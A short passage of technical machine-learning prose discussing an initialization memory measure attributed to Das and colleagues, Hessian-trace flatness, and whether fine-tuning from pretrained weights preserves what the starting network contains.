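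Das and colleagues' initialization memory measure would also work for models that don't fit their training data exactly. It is the difference between the highest and lowest average results across scales of the initial weights. For language models, the result could be accuracy on later tasks at a fixed loss. A large value would mean that training preserves differences between starting points. A small value would be harder to interpret, because either a true posterior sampler or a strongly biased optimizer could produce it. The trace of the Hessian could help distinguish models with equal loss, but like other local measures of flatness, it can change when the weights are rescaled.

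Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can meet the condition of zero training errors. But it starts from pretrained weights, so the reply that real training starts from random weights no longer applies. If the steps are small, fine-tuning may keep much of what the pretrained network contains, as plain SGD did when it started from a network that had memorized random labels.
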